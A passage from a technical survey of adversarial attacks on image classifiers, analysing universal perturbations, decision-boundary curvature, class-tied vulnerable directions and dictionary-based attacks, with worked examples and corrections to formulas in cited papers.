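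$$\text{fooling rate} \;\ge\; \Pr\!\big(m_f(X) \le \alpha\varepsilon/2\big) - \delta - \gamma ,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of inputs with alignment below $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ the share with gradients shorter than $\beta$. With an alignment of 0.5, for example, a budget of 4 reaches every input with a margin of at most 1, provided the function is smooth enough.

If the gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within the budget, the same argument gives the better condition $m_f(x) \le (\alpha - \theta/\beta)\,\varepsilon$. (The paper prints the factor as $1-\theta/(\alpha\beta)$, without the $\alpha$ in front. For a linear classifier, where $\theta = 0$, that version would guarantee success however badly the subspace was aligned.)

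The alignment condition also shows why the top eigenvector of the gradient matrix is a good universal direction. For a unit vector $u$, the squared alignment with the gradient, averaged over inputs, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top\eta)^2\big] = u^\top M u, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\eta^\top\big].$$

The unit vector $u$ that maximizes $u^\top M u$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the average squared alignment between $u$ and the unit gradients. On a sample, this eigenvector is the leading left singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the unit gradients.

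The eigenvalues of $M$ sum to 1. If the first $k$ sum to $s_k$, the span of the corresponding eigenvectors has alignment below $\alpha$ for at most a fraction $(1-s_k)/(1-\alpha^2)$ of inputs. For $k=1$, this is the inequality that Kamath and colleagues proved for singular vectors. With $s_k = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, alignment is below 0.5 for at most about 13% of inputs. A random $k$-dimensional subspace has alignment of only about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

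Dohmatob and colleagues call $M$ a covariance matrix, and in their experiments they subtract the average gradient direction before computing it. This can remove the direction an attacker needs. If all the inputs of the linear classifier A are on one side of its boundary, their gradient directions are identical, so subtracting the average leaves a matrix of zeros. The inequality remains true, because subtracting the average can only lower $s_k$, but the eigenvector is then the best direction only for the part of the gradient directions that varies between inputs.

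They tested the bounds on small two-class problems, including a convolutional network that separated handwritten zeros from eights. They computed the matrix from 1,000 gradients and found that its largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others. The fooling rate along the corresponding eigenvector rose quickly as the allowed perturbation grew, and it stayed above the bound. But a task with two digits has only one boundary, so its gradients are more likely to share a direction than those of a task with 1,000 classes.

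### A boundary that wraps around the input

Bending in the boundary hurts the attacker in this bound, because $L$ has to allow for the worst case, but helps the attacker in the second theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The effect depends on which way the boundary bends.

Suppose an input is at distance 1 from the nearest point of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a sideways step, at a right angle to the normal, never crosses it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 2 with the input inside, the input is 1 from the centre, and a sideways step in either direction crosses the circle after $\sqrt{2^2-1^2} = 1.73$. For a circle of radius $R$, this distance is $\sqrt{2R-1}$, which is only about 10 for a radius of 50. If the input is outside the circle, the boundary curves away from it and a sideways step never crosses.

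A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the boundary's curvature a positive sign when the boundary wraps around the input and a negative sign when it curves away. In many dimensions, the boundary has a curvature in every direction along it. The plane that contains the normal and a chosen direction cuts the boundary in a curve, and a circle fitted to that curve gives the curvature in that direction. The principal curvatures are the curvatures along a particular set of orthogonal directions that includes the most positively and the most negatively curved ones.

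The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the input is on. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses this to extend the argument to negative curvature. A boundary that curves away from one input curves around an input on the other side, so a negatively curved direction can be a weakness for the neighbouring class.

For the second theorem, suppose again that each input is at distance 1 from the boundary. Take a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions and cut through the boundary in the plane of $n(x)$ and a direction $v$ in $S$. For almost every input and all but a share $\beta$ of these directions, the input's own region must lie inside a circle of radius $1/(2\kappa)$ that touches the boundary at its nearest point. (The paper draws the radius as $1/\kappa$, but its inequality omits the factor ½ in the second-order approximation.) If this holds out to the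 length

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa} + \frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} ,$$

then one fixed vector of length at most $\rho$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of the inputs.

The proof again draws a random vector $v = \rho u$ from $S$, with $u$ of length 1. Putting $v$ into the equation of the circle shows that the label changes if

$$\kappa\rho^2 + (1-2\kappa)\,\rho\, u^\top n(x) \;\ge\; 1-\kappa .$$

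The first term is positive whichever way $v$ points, and it grows with the square of $v$'s length. The second term can have either sign, but it is usually small because a random direction in $m$ dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the normal. The formula for $\rho$ makes $v$ long enough for the first term to outweigh a negative second term in all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases.

In 100 dimensions, with a radius of 50 and $\delta = 0.1$, the length is 34.5. If $\beta$ is 0, a single vector of this length with a fixed sign fools 90% of inputs. For the same $m$ and $\delta$, the flat theorem gives a length of 165 even if the normals lie entirely in $S$, and it still lets the sign vary. Adding dimensions increases the flat bound but decreases the curved bound, as long as the boundary also wraps around the inputs in the added directions.

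The theorem for curved boundaries does not require the normals to have anything in common, as a result by Dohmatob and colleagues shows in an extreme case. If the points of one class evenly fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, a step of length $\varepsilon$ in any fixed direction moves at least a fraction $1-e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}$ of them outside the ball. With 150,528 dimensions, a step of 0.015 moves more than 98% of them outside. Yet their normals are spread evenly over all directions, so the singular value spectrum of the normals would be as flat as that of random vectors. A slowly falling spectrum therefore rules out a universal perturbation only if the boundary is flat, as it is for classifier B. Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so this example shows what curvature can do but doesn't model an image classifier.

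### Shared curvature in trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a positively curved subspace in LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. At the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images, they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two class scores. They restricted each Hessian to directions along the boundary, averaged the 100 matrices, and took the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in the span of the first few eigenvectors was clearly positive.

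This is a weaker condition than the theorem's, which requires the boundary to curve enough along almost every direction in the subspace, over the full length of the perturbation. Testing random vectors from the subspace as attacks is more convincing. They fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the span of the leading singular vectors of the normals did worse.

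The rate of 85% is hard to reconcile with a single flat boundary near each image, because such a boundary can be crossed in only one of two opposite directions. A random draw is as likely to give $-v$ as $v$. If each fools 85% of images on average, each fails on only 15%, so at least 70% of images must be fooled by both. Two flat boundaries with different classes, one on either side of the image, would also produce this result, and the experiment doesn't exclude them.

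Only slight curvature is needed. With 3,072 pixel values, random noise has to be about 55 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary to cross it, and a fifth of that is 11 times the distance. By the circle formula, a sideways step of 11 times the distance crosses any boundary that wraps around the image with a radius of up to 61 times the distance. A boundary with the largest such radius would look almost flat over a step no longer than the distance itself.

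For ImageNet, the evidence for shared positive curvature comes from cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted in planes containing the image's normal and a universal perturbation. The boundary curved strongly around the images in these planes but was almost flat in planes with random directions. The algorithm that found the perturbation doesn't use curvature. But a fixed vector $v$ can also fool more than 50% of images when the boundaries are flat, if most normals have a component of the same sign along $v$, as when it pushes many images towards one dominant label. Adding $-v$ to the same images would help to separate the two explanations, because $-v$ should still fool them if $v$ is a sideways step across a curved boundary, but not if $v$ pushes them towards a dominant label.

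The subspace also helps explain why repeated runs of the algorithm produce such different perturbations. Random vectors drawn from it had cosines below 0.1 with one another, yet fooled the network on most images.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. Most were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones predominated. To test whether images share the curved directions, they collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and computed the leading singular vectors of this collection. Near 1,000 unseen images, LeNet's boundary was much more curved along the first of these vectors than along random directions.

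The network is also most sensitive in these directions. Noise within the span of the first 200 changed LeNet's predictions far more often than noise orthogonal to it. Input-specific perturbations had on average 64% of their length in this span for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random vectors. These shares are 41% and 36% in squared length, so by that measure more than half of a typical attack lies outside the shared curved directions.

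The paper is less clear about the sign of the average curvature. The text gives a negative average near natural images, which matches the detection algorithm. But a table lists a positive average for 97% of natural images on LeNet, and the formula in the definitions subtracts the scores in the opposite order from the algorithm, which reverses the sign. The difference between natural and attacked images doesn't depend on the sign convention, because a minimal attack moves an image just across the boundary, where the same piece of boundary has the opposite curvature. On GoogLeNet, a detector using the best threshold on average curvature distinguished the two with more than 95% accuracy, but accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations longer.

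Measuring curvature is also difficult because many of these networks are piecewise linear. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* points out that their boundaries consist of flat pieces, so the exact curvature is zero on each piece and undefined at the joins. The measured values describe how the boundary bends over many small pieces. That is the relevant scale for a long perturbation, but the values can depend on the step size used to estimate them.

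### Curvature around single images

Paiton and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with smooth units, for which second derivatives exist everywhere. They measured curvature at boundary points near 50 test images, in ten adversarial directions for each image.

Their main tool is the shape operator $s$, a matrix that describes how the boundary's normal turns as you move along the boundary. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. To measure curvature within a subspace, they take a matrix $P$ whose orthonormal rows span the subspace and compute the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix $P s P^\top$. These always lie between the smallest and largest principal curvatures. For example, if the boundary has curvature 0.5 along one axis and −0.1 along another, its curvature along the diagonal between them is the average, 0.2.

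Curvature was more extreme in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. In both these results and those on shared directions, the boundary is unusually curved where the network is easy to attack. A random direction mixes thousands of mostly small curvatures of both signs, so its curvature is close to their average.

The average tended to be negative for naturally trained networks, both over all directions and within the adversarial subspaces. A smaller test on a WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions per image, showed a similar pattern.

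Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards" the input, which could also mean a bulge in the input's direction. But they add that the boundary point nearest to an input can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the point's distance from the input. This restriction applies to a boundary that wraps around the input and not to one that bulges towards it, so their convention matches that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Some uncertainty remains because their derivation treats the boundary as the graph of a height function, and the sign of the curvature depends on whether height increases towards the input or away from it, which the formula alone doesn't specify.

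### The dispute over the formulas

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for curvature. Let $F$ be the difference between two class scores and $H$ its Hessian. The usual formula is

$$\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|_2}, \qquad P = I - \frac{\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top}{\|\nabla F\|_2^2},$$

where $P$ is now the projection that removes the component along the normal. Poole and colleagues used this version in 2016 for networks with random weights. The version in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis omits the division by $\|\nabla F\|_2^2$ inside $P$, and so does the one that Fawzi and colleagues print.

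Paiton and colleagues tested the formulas on spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, where every principal curvature is $1/r$. Their method was accurate to many decimal places. The version from the thesis had average errors of up to 150,000, and the version with the division had average errors between 0.01 and 5.

For a sphere of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, the error of the version with the division is $1/(nr)$ in every case. This is exactly the error that results when $n-1$ of the $n$ eigenvalues are correct and the last is zero. The last eigenvalue belongs to the normal, which does not lie along the boundary and has no curvature to measure. The formula is therefore correct once that zero is left out, and Paiton and colleagues' own derivation contains the same expression, up to sign, for directions along the boundary. Their claim that projecting the Hessian cannot give the right curvatures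 is wrong for this version.

The criticism is justified for the version without the division. Unless the gradient has length 1, $P$ is not a projection, and second derivatives along the normal distort the eigenvalues. The error may be only in the printed formula, not in the calculations, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their own cases. The curvature in a given direction along the boundary is unaffected, because $P$ leaves such a direction unchanged in either version.

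Random vectors from the shared subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images, and that result holds even if an error in the formula distorted the matrix whose eigenvectors span the subspace. Such an error would weaken only the explanation that the vectors work because of positive curvature.

### Whether the findings conflict

One group found boundaries that wrap around images, and the other found boundaries that curve away from them. These findings are compatible because the first concerns a few directions chosen for their positive curvature across many images, while the second is an average over all directions. In a CIFAR-10 network, the boundary extends in 3,071 directions. If ten of them had a curvature of 0.05 and all the others −0.001, the average would be −0.0008, and the ten would still form a positively curved subspace. In their text, Fawzi and colleagues reported both a negative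 average and a few strongly curved directions that images share.

The negative average within the adversarial subspaces is harder to dismiss, because those subspaces have only a few dimensions and were chosen for their closeness to the boundary. They were also chosen separately for each image, and the overlap that Fawzi and colleagues measured suggests that such directions lie only partly in the shared curved subspace. If so, the boundary can curve away from an image along most of its own attack directions and still wrap around it along the shared ones. This might happen if regions of other classes bulge towards the image from several sides. Each bulge would curve away from the image, but together they would keep the boundary close in many orthogonal directions.

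The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but nobody has tested them on the same network. A direct test would restrict Paiton and colleagues' shape operator to a subspace computed from many images and compare the resulting curvatures with those in each image's own subspace. If the boundary of their smooth networks also curved away from most images in the shared subspace, positive curvature could not explain universal perturbations on those networks.

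## Views in between: directions tied to a class, and attacks built from a common set of directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over all pairs of classes when they looked for curvature that images share, so their result doesn't show which class a curved direction leads to. Jetley, Lord and Torr, in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, did the calculation for one class at a time and found that some directions work on most images because they raise or lower the score of a particular class.

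### Class scores along a fixed direction

For a target class $j$, Jetley and colleagues took every image the network assigned to another class $i$ and used DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary between $i$ and $j$. They averaged the boundary's curvature over these points and extracted the curved directions by the same method as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Along a positively curved direction, the boundary wraps around a typical image from another class, so a long enough step either way should lead into class $j$.

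They then moved images along these directions and recorded the scores. In one CIFAR-10 network, the most positively curved direction for the class "frog" is a pattern of stray streaks. Adding the pattern to a picture of a bird changed the label to frog, and so did subtracting it. Moving a picture of a ship either way along the most negatively curved direction for "ship" changed its label to another class. The flattest direction for "automobile" had almost no effect on the score of a picture of a truck.

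Along the curved directions, the class score rose or fell steadily over a large range, by about the same amount either way. The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the score is roughly a sum of separate contributions, one for each direction.

A simple formula shows how such curves produce a universal perturbation. Let $t$ be an image's component along the frog direction, and suppose that frog's score minus the highest other score is

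$$-G(x) + 0.05\,t^2,$$

where $G(x)$ depends only on the rest of the image. An image with $G = 5$ becomes a frog once $t$ passes 10 or −10, and an image with $G = 20$ once it passes 20 or −20. If the images start with $t$ close to 0, a fixed step slightly longer than 10 turns every image with $G$ up to 5 into a frog, whatever else it shows.

This explains the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed. Their algorithm doesn't target a particular label, but if the easiest directions each belong to a class, it will still push images into a few classes. It also means that curvature and dominant labels are compatible explanations. Both $v$ and $-v$ can cross a curved boundary into the same class, so a successful attack with $-v$ would not rule out a push towards a dominant label.

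Jetley and colleagues attribute the symmetry to contrast. A black bird and a white bird differ from a blue sky in opposite ways, yet both are birds, so a useful feature of natural images has to work regardless of its sign. MNIST digits always have the same contrast, and networks trained on them don't always show the symmetry. But applying this explanation to the dominant labels is an extrapolation, because those labels appeared on ImageNet and the curvature analysis covers only networks for small images.

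*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* computes a separate perturbation for the images of each class and finds that some ImageNet classes are harder to misclassify this way than others.

### Accuracy without the vulnerable directions

If a network uses the curved directions as features, it should classify well from them alone. Jetley and colleagues tested this by choosing $d$ directions per class, building an orthonormal basis $Q$ for their span, and replacing each image $x$ with its projection $QQ^\top x$. A fairly small number of the most curved directions was often enough to determine the classification, whether the curvature was positive or negative, and the flattest directions contributed little. Over the most curved directions, accuracy was almost identical on training and test images, so the vulnerable directions do not result from overfitting.

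The leading singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern without any second derivatives, which made it practical to include ImageNet networks. The frog score shows why this can work. Its slope at an image with component $t$ is $0.1\,t$, so the gradients of different images lie along the same axis. They can point in opposite directions, but flipping a perturbation's sign does not change these singular vectors.

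In another experiment, Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to a chosen subspace by projecting its gradients onto it. The attack found short perturbations only in subspaces that the network also used for classification. The researchers concluded that the network's accuracy and vulnerability depend on the same directions.

This link is partly true by definition, because if a network's scores never change along a direction, an attacker gains nothing from that direction and removing it from the image can't change the label. The experiments also show that a few sensitive directions are enough to label new images correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR, however, DeepFool needed the shortest perturbations in the subspaces that retained the most of the images' norm. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from keeping more of the image, and comparing subspaces that retain equal amounts would help to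 settle this.

If the same view is right, a defence that discards vulnerable directions will reduce accuracy and leave the remaining directions open to attack. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They shrank each photograph and enlarged it again before classification, which removes fine detail. For the attacks, they used DeepFool perturbations computed for the network without this resizing step, at their original length and at several multiples of it.

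| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy without attack | Fooling rate, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

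Shrinking images to 200 pixels stops two thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, but making the perturbations longer restores most of their effect. DeepFool perturbations only just cross the boundary, so losing a little of their length is enough to stop them. Even at ten times the length, the perturbations that remain after shrinking to 100 pixels have only about 1.5% of the norm of the image.

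The fooling rate at the original length rises as the images get smaller, although less of the perturbation survives. This is probably because Jetley and colleagues counted any change from the original photograph's label as a successful attack, including changes caused by shrinking alone. The rates at the original length therefore understate how many attacks the shrinking stopped.

Shrinking to 100 pixels removes 41% of the perturbations' average length but only 3% of the images' average length, and AlexNet's accuracy still falls by almost ten points. So AlexNet relies on fine detail that makes up very little of the image. Nobody retrained the network on the smaller images, and doing so might recover some of the accuracy. The experiment shows how an existing network is affected by losing the directions that shrinking removes, but it doesn't show that every accurate network must depend on them.

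### Reading the original label from the perturbation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, looked for class structure in the perturbations. They collected the perturbations for a whole dataset and trained a linear classifier to recover each image's original label from its perturbation alone.

Their theorem is about a two-layer network with random weights,

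$$f(x) = a^\top \sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. There are $d$ input values and $m$ hidden units. The entries of $W$ are normally distributed with variance $1/d$ and those of $a$ with variance $1/m$. Every input has length $\sqrt d$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the attack is a single step along the gradient of the loss:

$$r(x) = -(1-s)\,y\,\nabla f(x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = W^\top D_x\, a .$$

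Here $s$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label, and $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit active on $x$ and a 0 for each inactive one.

The perturbations are linearly separable if one vector $v$ has a positive dot product with $y\,r(x)$ for every input in the dataset. The theorem states that $v = -W^\top a$ has this property for $n$ inputs with probability at least

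$$1 - 3Cn\left(e^{-c_1 d} + e^{-c_2 m}\right),$$

where $C$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. To see why, substitute $v$ into the dot product. Since $y^2 = 1$, it becomes

$$(1-s)\; a^\top W W^\top D_x\, a .$$

The factor $1-s$ is positive. If each hidden unit is active with probability ½, independently of the weights, the other factor has mean ½ and variance about $1/d + 5/(4m)$, so in a large network it is almost always positive. In fact, whether a unit is active depends on its weights, but only through the part of them that lies along $x$. A further step of the proof shows that this part contributes too little to change the sign.

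The label no longer appears in the last expression, so the theorem holds even if the labels are random. The linear classifier can recover the label only because the attacker used it to decide whether to raise or lower the score. With two classes, linear separability means that the gradients all have a positive dot product with one fixed direction.

In this random network, the shared part is large. The vector $W^\top a$ has a length of about 1, each gradient has a length of about 0.71, and their dot product is about 0.5. Their cosine is 0.71, so a single direction accounts for half of every gradient's squared length. A typical score is about 0.7 from zero, so a step of about 1.4 along this direction, with the right sign, changes the label of a typical input. For an input with 3,072 values, that step is 2.5% of the input's norm. The random network is much more like classifier A than classifier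 B.

A second theorem extends the result to networks whose weights change very little while learning the training data (the neural tangent kernel regime). The same $v$, computed from the initial weights, still separates the perturbations. This requires a width $m$ that grows with $d$ and with a power of the number of training examples, which is far wider than practical networks. Both theorems cover only the perturbations. The proof that perturbed images are also separable needs many more values per image than there are images, and CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition because it has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images.

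In practice, the perturbations are separable even without such extreme widths. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 4 to 256, and at every width a linear classifier could recover the labels almost perfectly from one-step perturbations. They also trained a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.001, which keeps the weights fairly close to their starting values. A linear classifier fitted this network's perturbations perfectly throughout training. It also did well on perturbations of test images, although no linear classifier could fit the original images well.

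At a learning rate of 0.1, separability weakened as training went on. The gradient of the usual loss for several classes suggests why. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\left(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\right).$$

In an untrained network the probabilities are nearly equal, so the weights in this sum depend only on $y$. In a trained network one wrong class often dominates the sum, and which class dominates varies between images with the same label. The perturbation then depends on the nearest competing class as well as the original class. Zhang and colleagues made the probabilities more even while computing the perturbations, and separability improved, which is consistent with this explanation.

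Even for the network trained at the higher rate, a linear classifier was more accurate on the perturbations than on the images, and a two-layer network could fit the perturbations perfectly. Varying the number of projected gradient descent steps from 5 to 100 made little difference. The perturbations were substantially more separable for adversarially trained networks, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to those networks' higher training loss.

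They also tried attacks aimed at a chosen label and found that a linear classifier could predict this target from the perturbation. But the target was always the next class in the list, so it could be worked out from the original class. The test therefore can't show whether the pattern in the perturbation is tied to the original class or to the target. Choosing targets at random would separate these two possibilities.

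High training accuracy is also weaker evidence when the linear classifier has many parameters. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) reported 100% training accuracy on perturbations for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and suggested that this might be because the classifier has ten times as many parameters as for CIFAR-10. The success on perturbations of unseen images is stronger evidence, because memorising the training set would not produce it.

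Perturbations can be linearly separable by class and still span many dimensions. A linear classifier for ten classes uses only the perturbation's dot products with its ten weight vectors, so anything orthogonal to those vectors doesn't affect the output. Each perturbation can therefore have a part that depends on its class and a large part that is specific to the image. In the random two-layer network, the two parts have equal squared length.

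### Attacks as combinations of shared directions

An attacker can also choose a few directions for the whole dataset and combine them differently for each image. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, did this with a method called SCADA. They wrote the perturbation for image $x_i$ as $Dv_i$, where the $M$ columns of $D$ are directions common to all images and $v_i$ holds the $M$ coefficients for that image. They then solved

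$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise over } D, v_1, \dots, v_N\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\lambda_1\|v_i\|_1 + \lambda_2\|Dv_i\|_2^2 + H\big(f(x_i + Dv_i),\, t_i\big)\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \|d_m\|_2 \le 1 \ \text{ for every column } d_m \text{ of } D .
\end{aligned}$$

The first term, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, favours attacks that use only a few directions. The second keeps the perturbation short. The third, $H$, is the cross-entropy loss for a wrong label $t_i$, which is low when the network gives that label. The limit on the columns prevents $D$ from growing while the coefficients shrink.

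The algorithm updates the directions and all the coefficients together. Each round takes a gradient step on the second and third terms, then shortens any column of $D$ longer than 1. To account for the first term, it moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. If the objective has not fallen enough, it shortens the whole step. To attack a new image, it keeps $D$ fixed, searches only for the coefficients, and then clips the pixels to their valid range.

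Frecon and colleagues learned eight directions from 128 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 128 others, against a small network with 62.8% accuracy. The wrong label was always the class the network ranked second. One attack changed the network's label for an image from frog to deer using only two of the eight directions, with coefficients of 0.63 and −0.78.

They report a better trade-off between fooling rate and perturbation size than existing attacks achieve. The input-specific attacks in their comparison made small changes but often failed. The failures must come from how those attacks were run, because an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a budget can always choose the one SCADA finds. DeepFool in particular normally continues until the label changes. The comparison suggests that eight directions can be enough to fool a weak network on many images, but it doesn't show that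 restricting an attack to eight directions makes it stronger.

Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, apply the idea to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a model called LIMANS. It expresses each input-specific perturbation as a linear combination of universal directions, and two stochastic gradient algorithms learn the directions and the attacks. They wanted to combine the success of input-specific attacks, which tend to transfer poorly to other networks, with the generality of universal ones. They report that LIMANS produces robust input-specific attacks with high probability and that these transfer well. *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* also reports good transfer between architectures for attacks built from a learned dictionary. A plausible reason is that directions which must work on many images can't depend on the peculiarities of one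 network's boundary near a single image.

### From one direction to a full basis

The number of directions $M$ connects the dataset-wide view to the local one. With $M = 1$ and the same coefficient for every image, the attack is a universal perturbation. If the coefficient can vary, the attack uses a universal direction, and the sign and step length can differ between images. If $D$ has as many independent columns as there are pixel values, it is invertible. Any perturbation $\delta$ can then be written as $Dv$ with $v = D^{-1}\delta$, so $D$ does not restrict the attack. Frecon and colleagues noted that varying $M$ could connect the universal and unrestricted attacks, but they tested only eight directions.

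For a flat boundary at distance $r$ with unit normal $n$, the shortest successful perturbation in the span of $D$ has length

$$\frac{r}{\|P_D\, n\|_2},$$

where $P_D$ is the projection onto the span. The three inputs with normals (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), each at distance 1 from its boundary, show how this length falls as $M$ grows. With only the leading singular vector (0.92, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23), every input needs a length of 1.15. Adding the direction (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0) reduces this to 1.03 for the first two inputs but doesn't help the third. With a suitable third direction, the span contains all three normals, and each input needs only its distance of 1. A fourth direction completes the basis but brings no further gain.

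Choosing a separate coefficient for each image helps even when there is only one direction, because the coefficient's sign can differ between images. If the third input is on the other side of its boundary, a length of 1.15 is still enough, whereas a single fixed vector needs a length of 2.75.

The number of directions needed for a given success rate also distinguishes classifier A from classifier B. An attack with a budget of twice the distance to the boundary succeeds only if the normal's projection onto the span of the directions has a squared length of at least ¼. One direction is enough for all of A's inputs, even if they lie on both sides of the boundary. On B, the span of $M$ random directions captures on average $M/100$ of a normal's squared length, so about 25 directions are needed to fool the classifier on half of the inputs. Directions fitted to B's inputs would do somewhat better,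 but still much worse than on A.

With enough shared directions, every perturbation is a combination of them, so finding such a combination is not informative by itself. It becomes informative when the number of directions, $M$, is small compared with the number of pixel values and the directions also work on images that were not used to learn them. Even then, success shows only that the span of the directions contains some effective perturbation for each image, which may be much longer than the shortest one.

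In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu also build attacks from singular vectors, but they take the vectors from a Jacobian computed for the image under attack. The vectors can change completely from one image to the next, so the method belongs to the local view even though it uses linear combinations.

### A space learned from the whole dataset

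Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, object that most research studies the adversarial directions of individual examples, although decision boundaries and data distributions depend on the whole dataset. This is a good reason to measure across a dataset, but only the measurements can show whether inputs share adversarial directions. Training on a dataset could in principle produce a boundary like classifier B's, with a different orientation near every input.

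Liu and Canu represent each perturbation as a linear combination of adversarial directions followed by a non-linear projection, such as clipping every pixel change to a fixed limit. The projected perturbation may lie outside the span of the directions, for the same reason that clipping can make orthogonal perturbations non-orthogonal. The directions are then better understood as components used to build the attacks than as spanning a subspace that contains them.

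A greedy algorithm learns the set of directions for the whole dataset. Paiton and colleagues also searched greedily, but for one image at a time. Liu and Canu concluded from experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that there is an adversarial space embedded within the full data space.

They also found that the space learned on one network is "model-agnostic", meaning that it carries over to other networks. In preliminary experiments by Frecon and colleagues, the learned patterns depended on the network's architecture as well as on the dataset. Both findings could hold despite the apparent conflict, because different patterns can span the same space. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Comparing the spans, rather than comparing the patterns by eye, would show whether the findings disagree.

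Liu and Canu also find that the space learned on a naturally trained network is a subset of the one learned on a robust network. Strictly, this would mean that every direction in the first space is a combination of directions in the second. Spaces estimated from data rarely contain one another exactly, so in practice containment is a matter of degree. One can measure the degree by projecting each direction of the natural network's space onto the robust network's space and calculating what fraction of its squared length remains.

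The size of the robust network's space affects this measurement. A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions contains on average $k/d$ of any direction's squared length. For CIFAR-10, a random space of 300 dimensions would contain about 10% and one of 1,500 dimensions about 49%, even if the networks were unrelated. The overlap must be well above this level to be evidence that one space lies inside the other. The containment must also be one-sided, because if each space contained the other equally well, the two networks would share the same space.

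## Whether attacks on single inputs lie in the shared subspace

If a small shared subspace contains an effective perturbation for most inputs, the inputs may share a weakness, or almost any subspace of that size might have worked. Small subspaces chosen without any knowledge of the network often contain attacks. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack called SimBA, which changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen pixel values of an ImageNet photograph, out of about 150,000, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed and sized at random. The subspace had 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, but it still contained a perturbation that was too faint to see and changed a photograph's label to "pineapple".

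Finding attacks in a shared subspace is therefore evidence of sharing only if a random subspace of the same size does worse.

### The cost of attacking in a random subspace

As before, if a flat boundary is at distance $D$ and has unit normal $n$, the shortest successful perturbation in a subspace $S$ has length $D/\|P_S n\|_2$. Drawing an $m$-dimensional $S$ at random with $n$ fixed gives the same projected lengths as fixing $S$ to the first $m$ coordinate axes and drawing $n$ at random. The $d$ squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the first $m$ of them add up to $m/d$ on average. The smallest perturbation therefore grows by a factor of about

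$$\frac{\|r_S\|_2}{\|r\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},$$

where $r$ is the smallest perturbation in the full space and $r_S$ the smallest in $S$.

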